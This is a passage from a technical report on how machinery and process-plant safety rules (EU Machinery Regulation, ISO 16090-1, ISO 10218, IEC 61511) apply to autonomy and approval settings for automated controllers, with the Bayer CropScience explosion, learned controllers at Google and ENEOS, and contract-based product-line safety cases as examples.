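The Regulation's ergonomic principles favour the approval setting over the supervised one. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine should communicate clearly to operators what it is going to do and why, which is what an approver needs. Manufacturers should also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Spending a whole shift watching a robot arm that is nearly always right requires that kind of concentration, so a manufacturer would struggle to justify relying on the person watching.

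### Recording who changed the setting

Under point 1.1.9, a machine must collect evidence of any modification of its software or configuration, and of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in the software. An autonomy setting stored in software is part of the configuration on any ordinary reading, so the machine should log each change to it. Investigators can then see which setting was in force when something went wrong, and the plant can count the hours the machine has run in each, although the log does not stop anyone from choosing the wrong setting.

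A change of mode should normally be someone's deliberate act. Point 1.2.3 requires "voluntary actuation" of a control for a significant change in operating conditions, unless the machine is in automatic mode and the change creates no hazard. A software update that silently turned approval off on the robot arm would be hard to reconcile with this rule. Updates can make such changes in other products, as when auto mode became the starting mode in Claude Code. Who is responsible for such a change under EU law depends partly on whether the manufacturer had foreseen it.

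### Autonomous mobile machinery

The Regulation has separate rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless truck in a warehouse. Under point 3.2.4, these machines must, where relevant, have a supervisory function. This remote link lets a supervisor receive information and alerts, stop or start the truck, and send it to a safe position. The truck must be unable to operate when this function is inactive.

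The supervisory link must be active, but the truck can run while nobody is watching it, because the definition of the supervisory function describes the surveillance as "non permanent". The truck's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while it carries out a supervisor's order. The manufacturer must also confine the truck to an enclosed, protected zone, equip it to detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. The truck is therefore in the unsupervised setting even though it has a supervisor, because its safety does not depend on the supervisor catching its errors.

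Makers of other autonomous products could copy this arrangement by allowing the unsupervised setting only while the alerts and the remote stop are working. On the distillation column, this would prevent a frozen data link from leaving the last setpoint in force all night, as long as losing the link put the column into a safe state.

The restriction on the supervisor's orders is less worth copying. The supervisor may give orders only when the working area is visible, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are operational. That is sensible for starting a truck, but taken literally it also applies to stopping one, so a broken camera would disable the remote stop, which is almost certainly unintended. It would be safer for the truck to stop by itself when the camera fails.

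### The dispute over mode 3

Standards turn these legal requirements into specific speed limits and switch requirements. ISO 16090-1, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers milling machines and machining centres. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Machine Tools Safety* (2024) reprints the 2022 edition in full. For numerically controlled machines, the three main modes differ as follows.

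| Mode | Guards | Fastest straight-line movement | Spindle must stop within | What keeps the machine moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: automatic | Closed | Full speed of the machine | No limit specific to the mode | The program, once started |
| 2: setting | May be open | 2 metres a minute | 2 turns | An operator holding a control |
| 3: manual intervention | May be open | 5 metres a minute | 5 turns | An operator holding a control, even while a program runs |

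The control is often an enabling device, a switch that permits movement only while the operator holds it. The common three-position type stops the machine if the operator either lets go or squeezes too hard, since a frightened person may do either.

Mode 3 is optional, and it became controversial because some customers wanted more from it. Christoph Meyer and Helmut Bach explain why in *"Process observation" operating mode*, published by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work. A toolmaker may need to watch a long, difficult cut on an expensive workpiece, or to check quality while the machine runs because stopping would spoil the part. Setting mode is too slow for this, and nobody can reasonably hold an enabling switch for hours. Some workshops responded by defeating the guards, sometimes permanently. Process observation, an extended version of mode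 3, was meant to give them a lawful alternative.

Meyer and Bach call process observation a last resort. They acknowledge that customers often asked for it too hastily and that engineers repeatedly found technical alternatives. Where none existed, the workshop had to make up for the missing protection with training, more frequent instruction and strict control of the selector key. Those measures work only if managers enforce them, which KAN's article describes as a weak point.

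Britain's HSE took the position that the whole of mode 3 failed to satisfy the Machinery Directive, partly because it did not make full use of the available technical solutions. The British standards committee then voted against the first edition of ISO 16090-1. BSI, the national standards body, had to publish the standard anyway as a member of the European standards organisation CEN, but it printed the committee's reasons in the foreword to BSI's *Machine tools safety* (2018). Four of them concerned mode 3:

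- People could disable safeguards unnecessarily, without the extra protection needed to make up for it.
- The mode was originally for cases where access was absolutely necessary, but the standard gave no clear list of those cases.
- The standard set one minimum level of protection for every use of the mode, below what was technically achievable.
- The standard allowed manufacturers to drop the enabling device for ergonomic reasons, which reduced protection even with the suggested substitutes.

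The committee also objected that the standard specified no safety functions for the service mode, and raised problems unrelated to modes, such as the risk of machines throwing out workpieces. Manufacturers could still offer process observation after the vote, because they could use the three older European standards to show that they met the Directive, and two of those standards already included process observation.

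Meyer and Bach had answered HSE in 2017, arguing that mode 3 reduced the incentive to tamper with guards and that nobody had reported an accident during its use on machining centres or other machine tools. Meyer chaired the ISO working group on the safety of machining centres, so he was defending his own group's work. The absence of reported accidents is weak evidence unless we know how many machines had the mode, how many hours operators used it, and whether accident reports recorded it. The argument about tampering is plausible, but KAN's article gives no figures for how many guards were tampered with on machines with and without the mode.

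Both sides may have been right about different workshops. A permitted mode can lead some people to stop defeating the guards and others to open guards they would have left closed. Autonomy settings involve the same trade-off. Anthropic's auto mode gives programmers who are tired of approval prompts an alternative to bypassing nearly every check, but it also attracts people who would otherwise have reviewed each command. Whether such a mode improves safety overall depends on how many people switch to it from less protection and how many from more.

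The 2022 edition of ISO's *Machine tools safety* largely settled the argument about the enabling device in Britain's favour, since mode 3 now requires one in every case. It also renamed the "mode of safe operation" the "mode of operation". Manufacturers may provide mode 3 only if the work requires an open guard or a suspended protective device. The standard lists typical tasks, such as clearing chips or testing a program, but the word "typical" means that other tasks may also qualify.

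Some customers still could not hold a switch for hours. A note in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint states that an enabling device may be impractical for long observation, and allows an additional mode with further protective measures. The manufacturer must choose those measures, because machining processes vary too much for a standard solution, though a technical report with examples is planned. ISO had approved a similar project for turning machines in 2021, listed as *Machine tools*. Manufacturers therefore have to make their own safety argument for the mode that caused much of the dispute.

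The order of steps for changing modes is also useful for autonomy settings. To go from mode 1 to mode 3, the machine must slow down and start monitoring the lower limits before it allows the guards to open. To go back, the guards must close before the machine may speed up. Similarly, a reactor's control system could confirm that the trip is in service and the setpoint limits are active before the optimiser starts writing setpoints unsupervised. Operators who want the more convenient setting would have to get the protection working first.

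### Speed limits and enabling devices on robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has a similar scheme. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, describes a lockable selector with one mode per position, or a substitute such as access codes. The modes are automatic, manual reduced-speed and manual high-speed. In a manual mode, the operator typically moves the robot with a hand-held control that includes an enabling device.

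Each form of protection also has its own dependability target. Machinery standards grade safety functions by performance level (PL), from a, the lowest, to e. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, reduced speed means at most 250 millimetres a second. The function that enforces this limit and the enabling function, which stops the robot when the operator releases the enabling device, must both reach PL d, or safety integrity level (SIL) 2, by default. The emergency stop, which EU law treats as a backup to other safeguards and not a substitute for them, needs only PL c, or SIL 1. A designer can depart from these defaults after a more thorough risk assessment.

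The robot standard also separates the product from its use. The introduction to *Robotics* (2025), ÚNMS SR's Slovak edition, avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be validated as collaborative. Similarly, a manufacturer can certify that an optimiser's approval setting works, but whether approval protects anyone depends on the plant and its operators.

### How dependable must the selector be?

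If different modes need different protection, a fault in the selector can leave people with the wrong protection. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021) therefore treats mode selection as a safety function with its own performance level. A card reader or password can restrict who selects a mode, but it supplements the guards and cannot replace them. ISO 16090-1 likewise separates a security part, which keeps unauthorised people away from the selector, from a safety part, which ensures that only one mode is active. A password on an autonomy setting restricts who can change it, but does not ensure that the system asks for approval when the screen shows that approval is on.

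A milling machine's mode selector needs only PL a, the lowest performance level, if the machine has just modes 1 and 2. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, choosing the wrong mode does not create a hazard in this case because open guards and enabling devices trigger the necessary safety functions themselves. With more than two modes, the selector needs PL c, presumably because an open guard does not indicate whether the limits of mode 2 or mode 3 should apply.

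The same distinction matters for an autonomy setting. In the imaginary reactor, the trip has a PFD of 0.002, which is just low enough if an approver catches nine in ten hazardous proposals. If a selector fault let the optimiser write setpoints directly while the screen still showed the approval setting, and nobody noticed for a month, the trip would face ten times as many demands during that month.

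PL a allows up to 100 dangerous failures in a million hours, or almost one a year. At that rate, the reactor would burst about once in 6,000 years instead of once in 10,000. PL c allows at most 3 failures in a million hours, which would raise the accident rate by only about 2 per cent. If the plant installs a trip with a PFD of 0.0002 from the start, the reactor meets its target even with approval off, and the selector hardly matters. A plant can therefore buy either a trip that suits its most autonomous setting or a reliable selector.

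An autonomy setting may also change values inside the safety functions, such as the highest setpoint the optimiser may write. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, covers such values. People should enter them with a dedicated tool from the manufacturer that prevents unauthorised changes, checks that each value is within range, and detects data corruption during transfer to the machine. Someone must then verify that the machine holds the intended values. The 2025 robot standard has its own clause on setting safety function parameters. An ordinary settings menu with an approval switch would not meet these requirements, so it should not be able to change such limits.

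The mode shown on a screen is weaker evidence than the selector itself. The OPC Foundation publishes standards for exchanging data between industrial machines, and its machine-tool specification lets a machine report its mode over the network as manual, automatic, setup and so on. OPC Foundation's *MachineOperationMode* states that these values only represent the machine's status and "shall not be used in a safety relevant manner". A factory should not send a robot into a milling machine because the network reports setup mode. A plant also should not rely on a dashboard to confirm the approval setting. It can check the setting directly by submitting a harmless test proposal, leaving it unapproved, and confirming that nothing moves.

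## How do process plants control overrides and changes of mode?

A process plant can change mode several times in a shift, usually without anyone changing the safety equipment. On the distillation column, an operator may switch the steam valve to manual, set it 40 per cent open, return it to its controller an hour later, and let the optimiser choose setpoints overnight. Nobody recertifies the pressure trip each time. This is safe because the plant keeps control and protection in separate systems, and because someone has worked out in advance how often the trip will have to act in each mode.

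### Separate systems for control and safety

Operators adjust the basic process control system all day as it runs the plant, but they may not change the program of the safety instrumented system, which carries out the trips. The first edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) required the control system to be separate and independent enough not to compromise the trips, unless it was built to the same standard. The two systems may exchange information, so the trip's pressure reading can appear on the operator's screen. If the failure of a sensor or valve would create the need for a trip, the systems may share that device only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable, because the same failure could also disable the trip. Britain's regulator, HSE, wants control and safety functions to be independent wherever reasonably practicable,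 even for functions too modest to have a SIL (*Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*).

In manual mode, the operator sets the position of the valve. In automatic mode, a controller moves the valve to hold a setpoint the operator has chosen. In supervisory mode, a higher-level program such as the optimiser chooses the setpoint. The trip shuts off the steam at the same pressure in all three modes, because it responds only to the pressure.

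How often a plant needs a trip depends on its mode. IEC 61511 requires the hazard assessment to consider start-up, shutdown, maintenance and upsets as well as normal operation, and to record the assumed demand rates and any credit for human intervention. The specification for the safety system must then list the plant's modes and the trips that each one needs. These requirements imply that a plant can change modes freely only if its trips are good enough for the highest demand rate that any mode can produce, although the 2003 edition does not state this rule. On the imaginary reactor, a trip that is only just good enough for the approval setting would be ten times too weak for the unsupervised one.

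A plant might prefer to use an average demand rate. If the reactor spent a tenth of the year unsupervised, it would place about 0.095 demands a year on the trip, and a PFD of about 0.001 would be enough. The arithmetic is sound, but the safety calculation then depends on the limit on unsupervised hours, so someone has to enforce that limit.

A new mode can also make demands on the safety system harder to meet. An optimiser that raises a column's steam in one step may bring the column to its limit sooner than an operator who raises it in three, so a trip that was fast enough before may now be too slow. IEC 61511 also requires designers to identify conditions that are safe separately but dangerous together, such as several vessels venting to one flare. An operator would rarely push four columns to their limits at once, but an optimiser might if the most profitable setpoints are all close to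 those limits.

### Bypassing a trip

If the column's pressure sensor starts to drift and a technician has to replace it while the column is running, someone must first bypass the trip, or the work will shut the column down. The second edition of IEC 61511, from 2016, has detailed rules for such bypasses, and it was still the edition in the set of standards that IEC (2026) published in February. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?* and Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Bypass and Override* both quote its main clauses.

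Before bypassing the trip, the plant must have a hazard analysis showing that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough to keep the column running. These measures are planned, temporary substitutes for the trip, such as an extra operator who watches a separate gauge and can close the steam valve. When a trip without a backup develops a fault, the 2003 edition requires the substitute to reduce risk by at least as much as the healthy trip did. One extra operator normally can't do that for a SIL 2 trip, because a person is conventionally credited with reducing risk tenfold and a SIL 2 trip reduces it at least a hundredfold.

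Every bypass also needs authorisation. A key or password must protect the switch, and *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, adds that people should not share the passwords openly. Operators must know the maximum time the bypass may last. A note in the standard suggests enforcing that limit and capping the number of bypasses active at once.

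During the bypass, the pressure alarm and the manual shutdown button should keep working, and the operator's display should show that the trip is out of service. The plant logs the bypass, which also helps the next shift. Before restoring the trip, the operator follows a written procedure, because reconnecting it while the sensor reads above the limit would shut the column down at once. Elliott, who works for Schneider Electric, recommends the company's bypass software partly because it can prevent operators from removing a bypass in that situation.

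The time limit on a bypass matters because the risk builds up quickly. If the imaginary reactor ran for one eight-hour shift with its trip bypassed and nothing in its place, that shift would use up nearly half of a year's tolerable risk, even with an approver who caught nine in ten hazardous proposals. In the unsupervised setting, it would use up more than four years' worth. The control system should therefore require approval again as soon as someone bypasses the trip, even if the trip was checked before approval was switched off.

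Switching approval off is rather like a bypass, because it removes a safeguard that the risk calculation may have included. Most bypass rules still apply, but some are written for safeguards that will soon be restored.

| Rule for a bypass | Does it suit an autonomy setting? |
|---|---|
| Justification by hazard analysis | Yes, before anyone first uses the setting |
| Authorisation | Yes |
| Compensating measures | Yes, but they must be able to last for years |
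| Time limit | Only if the plant grants autonomy for a fixed period |
| Alarm | A permanent display suits it better |
| Logging | Yes |
| Restoration | Only if an approver is available |

An extra operator can cover for a safety trip during a repair, but no customer would switch approval off permanently and then pay someone to watch the valve. A permanent substitute has to be equipment, such as a better trip or an additional relief valve. Similarly, operators would soon ignore an alarm that stayed on for months.

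A plant could make autonomy temporary, with a permission that expires at the end of each shift. Someone would then have to reconsider it regularly, though renewing it could become a habit. The plant would also need a plan for when the permission expires with no approver on duty. The optimiser's proposals would then wait for approval, which is safe only if the column can hold its last setpoint until someone arrives.

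### Start-up overrides and changing trip points

Some trips prevent a plant from starting. For example, a trip that stops a pump whenever the flow is low would keep it from ever starting, because the flow is always low beforehand. Engineers therefore provide a start-up override. Instrumentation Tools distinguishes it from a maintenance override and calls for a more careful risk analysis and additional written procedures. Engineers usually implement it by forcing, which means making the safety controller use a value they enter instead of the real one. Instrumentation Tools prefers to build the override into the safety logic, which leaves a better record and allows conditions, such as ending the override as soon as the flow is established, or after two minutes if it never is.

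An autonomy setting could have similar conditions. The column's control system might allow the unsupervised setting only after the temperatures have been steady for an hour, and withdraw it when a shutdown begins.

A trip may also need different limits for different products. A reactor that makes two resins might have to trip at 90°C for one and 120°C for the other. IEC 61511 allows the safety system to switch between trip points according to the recipe, and the operator may choose which one applies. The 2003 edition recommends asking the operator to confirm the choice again and checking that the safety system has received the right selection. The 2016 edition makes that check compulsory. If the operator makes the selection in the basic control system, a fault there could leave the 120°C limit in force for the resin that should trip at 90°C. That part of the control system is therefore safety-related,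 and the plant loses some of the benefit of keeping the control and safety systems separate.

The same would happen if a plant wanted a lower trip point whenever approval was off. The plant can avoid this by using one trip point for every autonomy setting, if the process can run with it.

### The explosion at Bayer CropScience

On the night of 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience insecticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. Two workers died, and the county's emergency director advised more than 40,000 people to shelter indoors. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) traces the accident to a start-up in which staff had bypassed the interlocks meant to prevent it.

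The vessel, called the residue treater, destroyed leftover methomyl, a toxic insecticide, by heating it in solvent. At about 135°C, methomyl broke down soon after it entered. In a cooler vessel, it could accumulate and then react out of control. Interlocks kept the feed valve closed unless the contents were hot enough, the pressure was low enough and the liquid was circulating.

Bayer was restarting the unit after replacing both the vessel and the control system. Operators bypassed the temperature interlock, as some had done at earlier start-ups. They told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130°C, so they would open the feed valve by hand when the solvent was five or ten degrees too cold and let the reaction supply the remaining heat, which had worked before. Programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed. Changing a safety interlock required a password that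 operators did not have, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome interlocks during start-up.

This time nobody had filled the vessel with solvent or heated it. Faults upstream had also raised the methomyl in the feed from a typical level of about 22 per cent to as much as 40 per cent. An operator opened the feed valve at about 4 a.m., and the night shift did not tell the day shift. That evening the heat of the reaction began to raise the temperature. A closed valve had cut off the heater's steam, but the operator on duty believed the heater was working. When the pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m., the operator suspected a blocked vent and sent two colleagues to check. The vessel exploded eight minutes later.

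The relief system could protect the vessel only if the contents were less than 2 per cent methomyl, but investigators estimated that they were at least 40 per cent. The relief system's design assumed that the interlocks were active, so bypassing them defeated both layers of protection. A calculation that multiplied the two failure probabilities as if they were independent would have been badly wrong.

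Besides the bypasses, the Board blames an inadequate safety review before start-up, poor training on the new control system and a lack of technical support in the control room. But it describes the temperature and circulation interlocks as the most important layer of protection against too much methomyl in the vessel. These interlocks were part of the same control system that operators used to run the unit. A hazard review in 2005 had noted the lack of a separate safety instrumented system and found that operators could make unauthorised changes to the control program, but it did not recommend restricting their access.

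The review team also assumed that the interlocks stayed active in every operating mode, but some operators were bypassing them at start-up. The Board recommended that Bayer check every assumption in its hazard analyses and examine the risk of people deliberately bypassing a safeguard. A plant that claims credit for an approver could check that assumption against a log of the settings actually in use. If people keep switching approval off, the plant also needs to find out why. At Institute, a heater that reached 135°C would have removed the usual reason for the bypass.

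### Management of change

Plants handle lasting changes through a procedure called management of change. Someone describes the proposed change, the plant reviews its effect on safety, and a responsible person approves it before it takes effect. Replacing a part with an identical one is exempt.

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 also requires plants to identify changes outside the safety system that affect what it has to do. According to Instrumentation Tools, the standard's examples include redesigning the basic control system and changing the staffing of an area. Switching approval off for the first time can involve both, because the optimiser can then write setpoints and the operator no longer reviews them. It therefore needs a review even if nobody changes the trips.

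A plant does not need to repeat the review every time someone uses the switch if the first review covered both settings and found the trips good enough for the more demanding one. Moving between the settings is then ordinary operation, like moving between manual and automatic. A change that breaks one of the review's assumptions, such as wider setpoint limits or twice as many decisions a day, needs a new review. Such changes can happen gradually, without anyone proposing them. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* reports that the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires functional safety assessments throughout the life of the safety system, which offers some protection against this.

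### Moving a controller from advice to closed loop

Plants have long used advanced process control, software that coordinates many ordinary controllers. They have moved it from advising operators to closed loop, in which it adjusts the controllers directly. For closed-loop use, engineers build some of the operator's checks into the basic control system.

Clamps limit what the software can write. On the column, a clamp might accept only steam setpoints between 4 and 6 tonnes an hour, and limit each change to 0.1 tonnes. Bumpless transfer prevents a sudden jump when control changes hands. Suppose the optimiser has brought the steam valve to 40 per cent open, and the operator's last manual setting was 65 per cent. When the operator takes over, the manual control starts from 40 per cent, so the valve stays still until the operator moves it. The plant also needs a fallback in case the optimiser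 stops responding. The ordinary controller can take over with a setpoint engineers chose in advance, and an alarm can alert the operator.

Clamps usually earn only modest credit in a safety calculation because they belong to the basic control system. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 allows less than a tenfold risk reduction for a control system that does not meet the standard. The 2016 edition allows credit for up to two such layers, or a hundredfold in total, according to Control Global. A note in the 2003 edition adds that the control system may also have started the problem, which is a concern if the optimiser runs on it. A clamp might therefore replace most of the credit for an approver who catches nine in ten errors, but only if the dangerous setpoints fall outside the clamp's range. It would not stop a setpoint that is normally safe but too high for this week's feedstock.

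### Learned controllers that made the move

Google cools some of its data centres with a learned controller. In 2016, the controller only recommended actions, which operators vetted and carried out. The operators found this too laborious and asked whether they could get similar energy savings without carrying out the actions by hand, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). By 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly under their supervision.

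Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits the operators have set. The local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI violates a safety constraint, control passes smoothly to a neutral state, and conventional rules are available as a backup. Operators can also take over at any time.

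When Google moved to direct control, it gave the controller a narrower operating range and accepted that this might reduce the savings. The improvement in cooling efficiency still grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. The system also surprised operators by making colder water than usual in winter, which saved energy. This shows that operators who have approved a controller's limits may still not foresee what it will do within them. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still described the system in the present tense in January, although the 40 per cent saving it cites dates from 2016, before direct control.

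A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber, provides better evidence of current use. Operators of one distillation tower were adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article produced with Yokogawa's support, describes how a learned controller took over. ENEOS and Yokogawa trained it on a simulator built from plant data. When engineers found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy savings unclear, they sent it back for more training. For the next six months it only recommended settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

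In closed loop, the controller worked within rule-based limits. The plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks, and operators could stop the AI and return to conventional control. The controller's first long test, in January and February 2022, lasted 35 days. Operators never had to take over manually, and all the product met specification. According to Yokogawa (2022), the learning algorithm it developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology needs only a limited number of learning trials. Over the following year, the controller handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

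ENEOS then agreed to adopt the controller officially, and Yokogawa (2023) announced the agreement that March. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the controller as a normal part of operations. By 2026 it had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, and ENEOS had attributed no problems to the model. Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS manager, told a Yokogawa conference that the AI "was never the only safety barrier".

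These are the companies' own accounts, and the successes they report are mostly in energy use, product quality and uninterrupted operation. An assessor would also want to know how often each controller reached its limits, and how often the plant's interlocks had to act, both before and after the move to closed loop. The assessor could use those counts to check the demand rate assumed for the trips. They would be particularly useful at Google, which planned in 2018 to widen the controller's operating range as the technology matured.

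## How can one safety case cover many configurations?

An autonomy setting is rarely a product's only option. A product with n independent on/off options has 2ⁿ possible configurations, so ten options give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Autonomy settings alone can produce numbers like these. If a customer could set each of ten types of action to approval, supervised or unsupervised, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. An assessor who spent an hour on each combination would need about thirty working years.

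Engineers have traditionally written each safety case for one system in one fixed configuration. Designers of modular aircraft computers can move functions around, so this approach would require a new case for every present and future configuration, according to Bate and Kelly's *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*. Most of those cases would repeat one another, because the configurations form a product line, a family of products that share most of their design. Engineers can reuse what the cases share if they know which parts of the argument each option changes.

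### Which configurations need their own analysis?

Some combinations of options make no sense, and a feature model lists the rules that exclude them. Chechik's *Assuring Product Lines of Complex Systems* (2025) gives the example of a driver-assistance system with five features. Every car must have hardware monitoring, and lane centring requires both lane detection and an alarm system. Those two rules cut the 32 combinations to 10. Software updates raise the number again, because cars whose owners skip updates keep running older versions.

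When too many configurations remain, engineers may analyse only a few. *Variability management in safety-critical software product line engineering* (de Oliveira, Braga and colleagues, 2018) describes a drone with manual piloting as standard, to which the maker can add assisted, autopilot and autonomous modes. Combined with the drone's size, use and airspace, these modes give 84 variants. The researchers considered it prohibitive to analyse them all, so they chose two.

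The two variants needed different protection against the same hazard, a loss of all pilot commands. The researchers rated this hazard catastrophic for a drone with manual and autonomous modes in controlled airspace, which required the strictest level of software development. For a drone with all four modes in uncontrolled airspace, they rated it one step less severe and required the next level down. The variants differed in both modes and airspace, so it is unclear how much the modes mattered.

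For components that appear in many variants, de Oliveira and colleagues recommend the strictest level that any variant requires. A plant does the same when it buys a trip good enough for the unsupervised setting. But analysing only the most autonomous setting would miss hazards specific to the other settings, such as a fault that gets worse while a proposal waits for approval.

### Tracing options to hazards and arguments

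A company can write one safety case with marked choices and tie each choice to the product option that decides it. *A Safety Case Approach to Assuring Configurable Architectures of Safety-Critical Product Lines* (Habli and Kelly, 2010) shows how to do this in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In a GSN diagram, a claim at the top branches into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence.

They identify four places where an option can change the argument. Switching approval off on the imaginary reactor could affect all of them:

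- The description of the system changes, because no operator reviews the setpoints.
- The hazards change, because a frozen data link can leave a bad setpoint in force for hours.
- The safeguards change if a relief valve takes over from the approver.
- The way a safeguard works may change, for example if the plant replaces a slow trip with a faster one.

Each choice in the diagram has an "obligation", a note that names the design option behind it. One of Habli and Kelly's examples concerns thrust reversers, which help an aircraft brake on the runway and must not deploy in flight. Every product's argument includes three checks against deployment. It includes a fourth safeguard, a throttle interlock, only where the aircraft's maker requires one, and an obligation ties that branch to the design. Whoever assembles an aircraft's safety case therefore cannot claim credit for an interlock that the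 aircraft lacks.

The method also keeps an option from changing the rest of the argument. In an engine-control example, the argument that the engine will not spin dangerously fast relies on measurements of the air at the inlet. These come from either passive sensors, which use a dedicated pipe, or smart sensors, which use a shared data bus. The engineers argue that the piping has a backup if the sensors are passive, or that the bus keeps its users separate if the sensors are smart. The argument about engine speed depends only on the claim that the measurements arrive safely, so it stays the same whichever sensors the customer buys.

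Habli and Kelly warn against using the approach for novel, complex applications in poorly understood domains, where variation would add to the difficulty. A reactor with a learned optimiser is a mixed case, since engineers understand the reactor far better than the optimiser. The method also relies on engineers to notice every place where an option matters, because the notation does not show when a branch is missing.

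### Contracts between components

*Constructing Product-Line Safety Cases from Contract-Based Specifications* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2019) offers a way to check for missing branches. Each component has a contract made up of an assumption A and a guarantee G. A component satisfies its contract if combining it with any surroundings that meet A produces a system that meets G. If the surroundings do not meet A, the system need not meet G.

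Their example is the fuel gauge in trucks and buses made by Scania. The contract for the whole gauge assumes that the ignition is on and guarantees that the displayed volume is within 7 per cent of the real volume. This matters for safety because a heavy vehicle that runs out of fuel in traffic loses its power steering. The float, the level sensor, the program that estimates the volume and the display each have their own contract, and the guarantee of one component meets the assumption of the next.

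The contracts must fit together in three ways. Every assumption must follow from a neighbouring component's guarantee or from an assumption that already applies to the larger system. Every guarantee of a larger unit must follow from a guarantee of one of its parts. And guarantees must not depend on each other in a circle. For example, operators might skim the proposals because they expect a filter to have flagged the dangerous ones, while the filter's designers tolerate misses because they expect operators to read carefully. Both guarantees can then fail at once.

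Engineers represent options with presence conditions. A presence condition is a logical formula attached to a component, assumption or guarantee, and it is true for the products to which that item applies. For example, a different computer estimates the fuel level in diesel vehicles than in other vehicles, so the two estimating programs have different presence conditions. Scania can build these formulas from more than 40,000 on/off features. To get the contracts for one vehicle, engineers delete everything whose condition is false for that vehicle.

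Configuring a system can delete a component but keep another that relied on it. To prevent this, a program can check each assumption against the guarantees that could meet it. If the assumption has presence condition P and the guarantees have conditions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then P must imply "Q₁ or Q₂ or …" under the rules of the feature model. Each guarantee of a larger unit needs the same check. Further checks ensure that no contract remains after its component is deleted and that no assumption remains without a matching guarantee.

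The main theorem has three conditions:

1. All the checks on presence conditions pass.
2. Each guarantee really does imply the assumption or larger guarantee that it is supposed to support.
3. Each basic component satisfies its contract.

The whole system then satisfies its own contract in every valid configuration. In each one, every assumption that remains after the deletions still has something to meet it. Because the dependencies between components are not circular, some components rely only on what the whole system may assume, so their guarantees hold. Those guarantees meet the assumptions of the next components, and so on up to the guarantee of the whole system.

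With ten optional components, engineers would have to verify ten components and the connections between them instead of testing 1,024 complete systems. Nešić and colleagues conclude that testing the components separately makes integration testing unnecessary, which seems too optimistic for a real plant. Their theorem assumes that adding a component never undoes another's guarantee, and the contracts cover only the interactions that somebody wrote down. For example, two computers that each pass their tests may still overheat in the same cabinet. Nešić and colleagues also acknowledge that testing cannot prove the absence of faults, so an assessor has to judge how much confidence to place in the tests.

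### One autonomy option written as contracts

The only rule the imaginary reactor's feature model needs for autonomy is that exactly one of the three settings is on. The reactor must burst no more than once in 10,000 years. Its trip has a PFD of 0.002, so the trip's contract is that the reactor meets this target if the trip faces at most 0.05 demands a year. The approver's contract is that if the optimiser makes at most 0.5 hazardous proposals a year, at most 0.05 a year take effect.

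The approver's presence condition is "approval", but the trip and its assumption are present in every setting. The check is therefore whether "approval, supervised or unsupervised" implies "approval", and it fails because the supervised and unsupervised settings have no approver. The plant cannot complete the safety case until something else limits the demands or the consequences when approval is off. The engineers find this gap without first analysing the unsupervised reactor.

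An independent relief valve with a PFD of 0.1 closes the gap if the feature model requires it whenever approval is off. The three settings then have the following contracts.

| Setting | Assumption | Protection in service | Guaranteed limit on bursts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | At most 0.5 hazardous proposals a year, of which an operator rejects at least 9 in 10 | Trip | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0001 |
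| Supervised | At most 0.5 hazardous setpoints a year, of which a watcher reverses at least half in time | Trip and relief valve | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.00005 |
| Unsupervised | At most 0.5 hazardous setpoints a year | Trip and relief valve | 0.5 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0001 |

Every row also assumes that the people and the equipment fail independently of one another, and the written contract has to say so.

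The supervised contract assumes more than it needs to. With the valve in service, the reactor meets its target even if the watcher catches nothing, so the plant can use the unsupervised contract for both settings and doesn't have to measure how good its watchers are. In general, a contract that assumes less can cover more settings. By contrast, the safety case in Chechik's driver-assistance example assumes that the driver is present, conscious and able-bodied. If the car also had an unsupervised setting, that assumption would need a presence condition.

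All three contracts for the reactor assume at most 0.5 hazardous proposals or setpoints a year, and something has to guarantee that limit. A maker can verify a valve or a short program against such a figure, but can't verify a learned component in the same way.

### Letting a computer check the argument

In a real product, each presence condition can run to several lines of logic, and people make mistakes with them. *PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a computer to check the reasoning. Its central idea is "lifting", which means redesigning a single-product analysis to run once on the whole product line and label each result with the configurations it covers.

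A lifted analysis is correct if and only if, for every configuration, running it on the whole product line and then picking out the result for that configuration gives the same result as running the ordinary analysis on that configuration alone.

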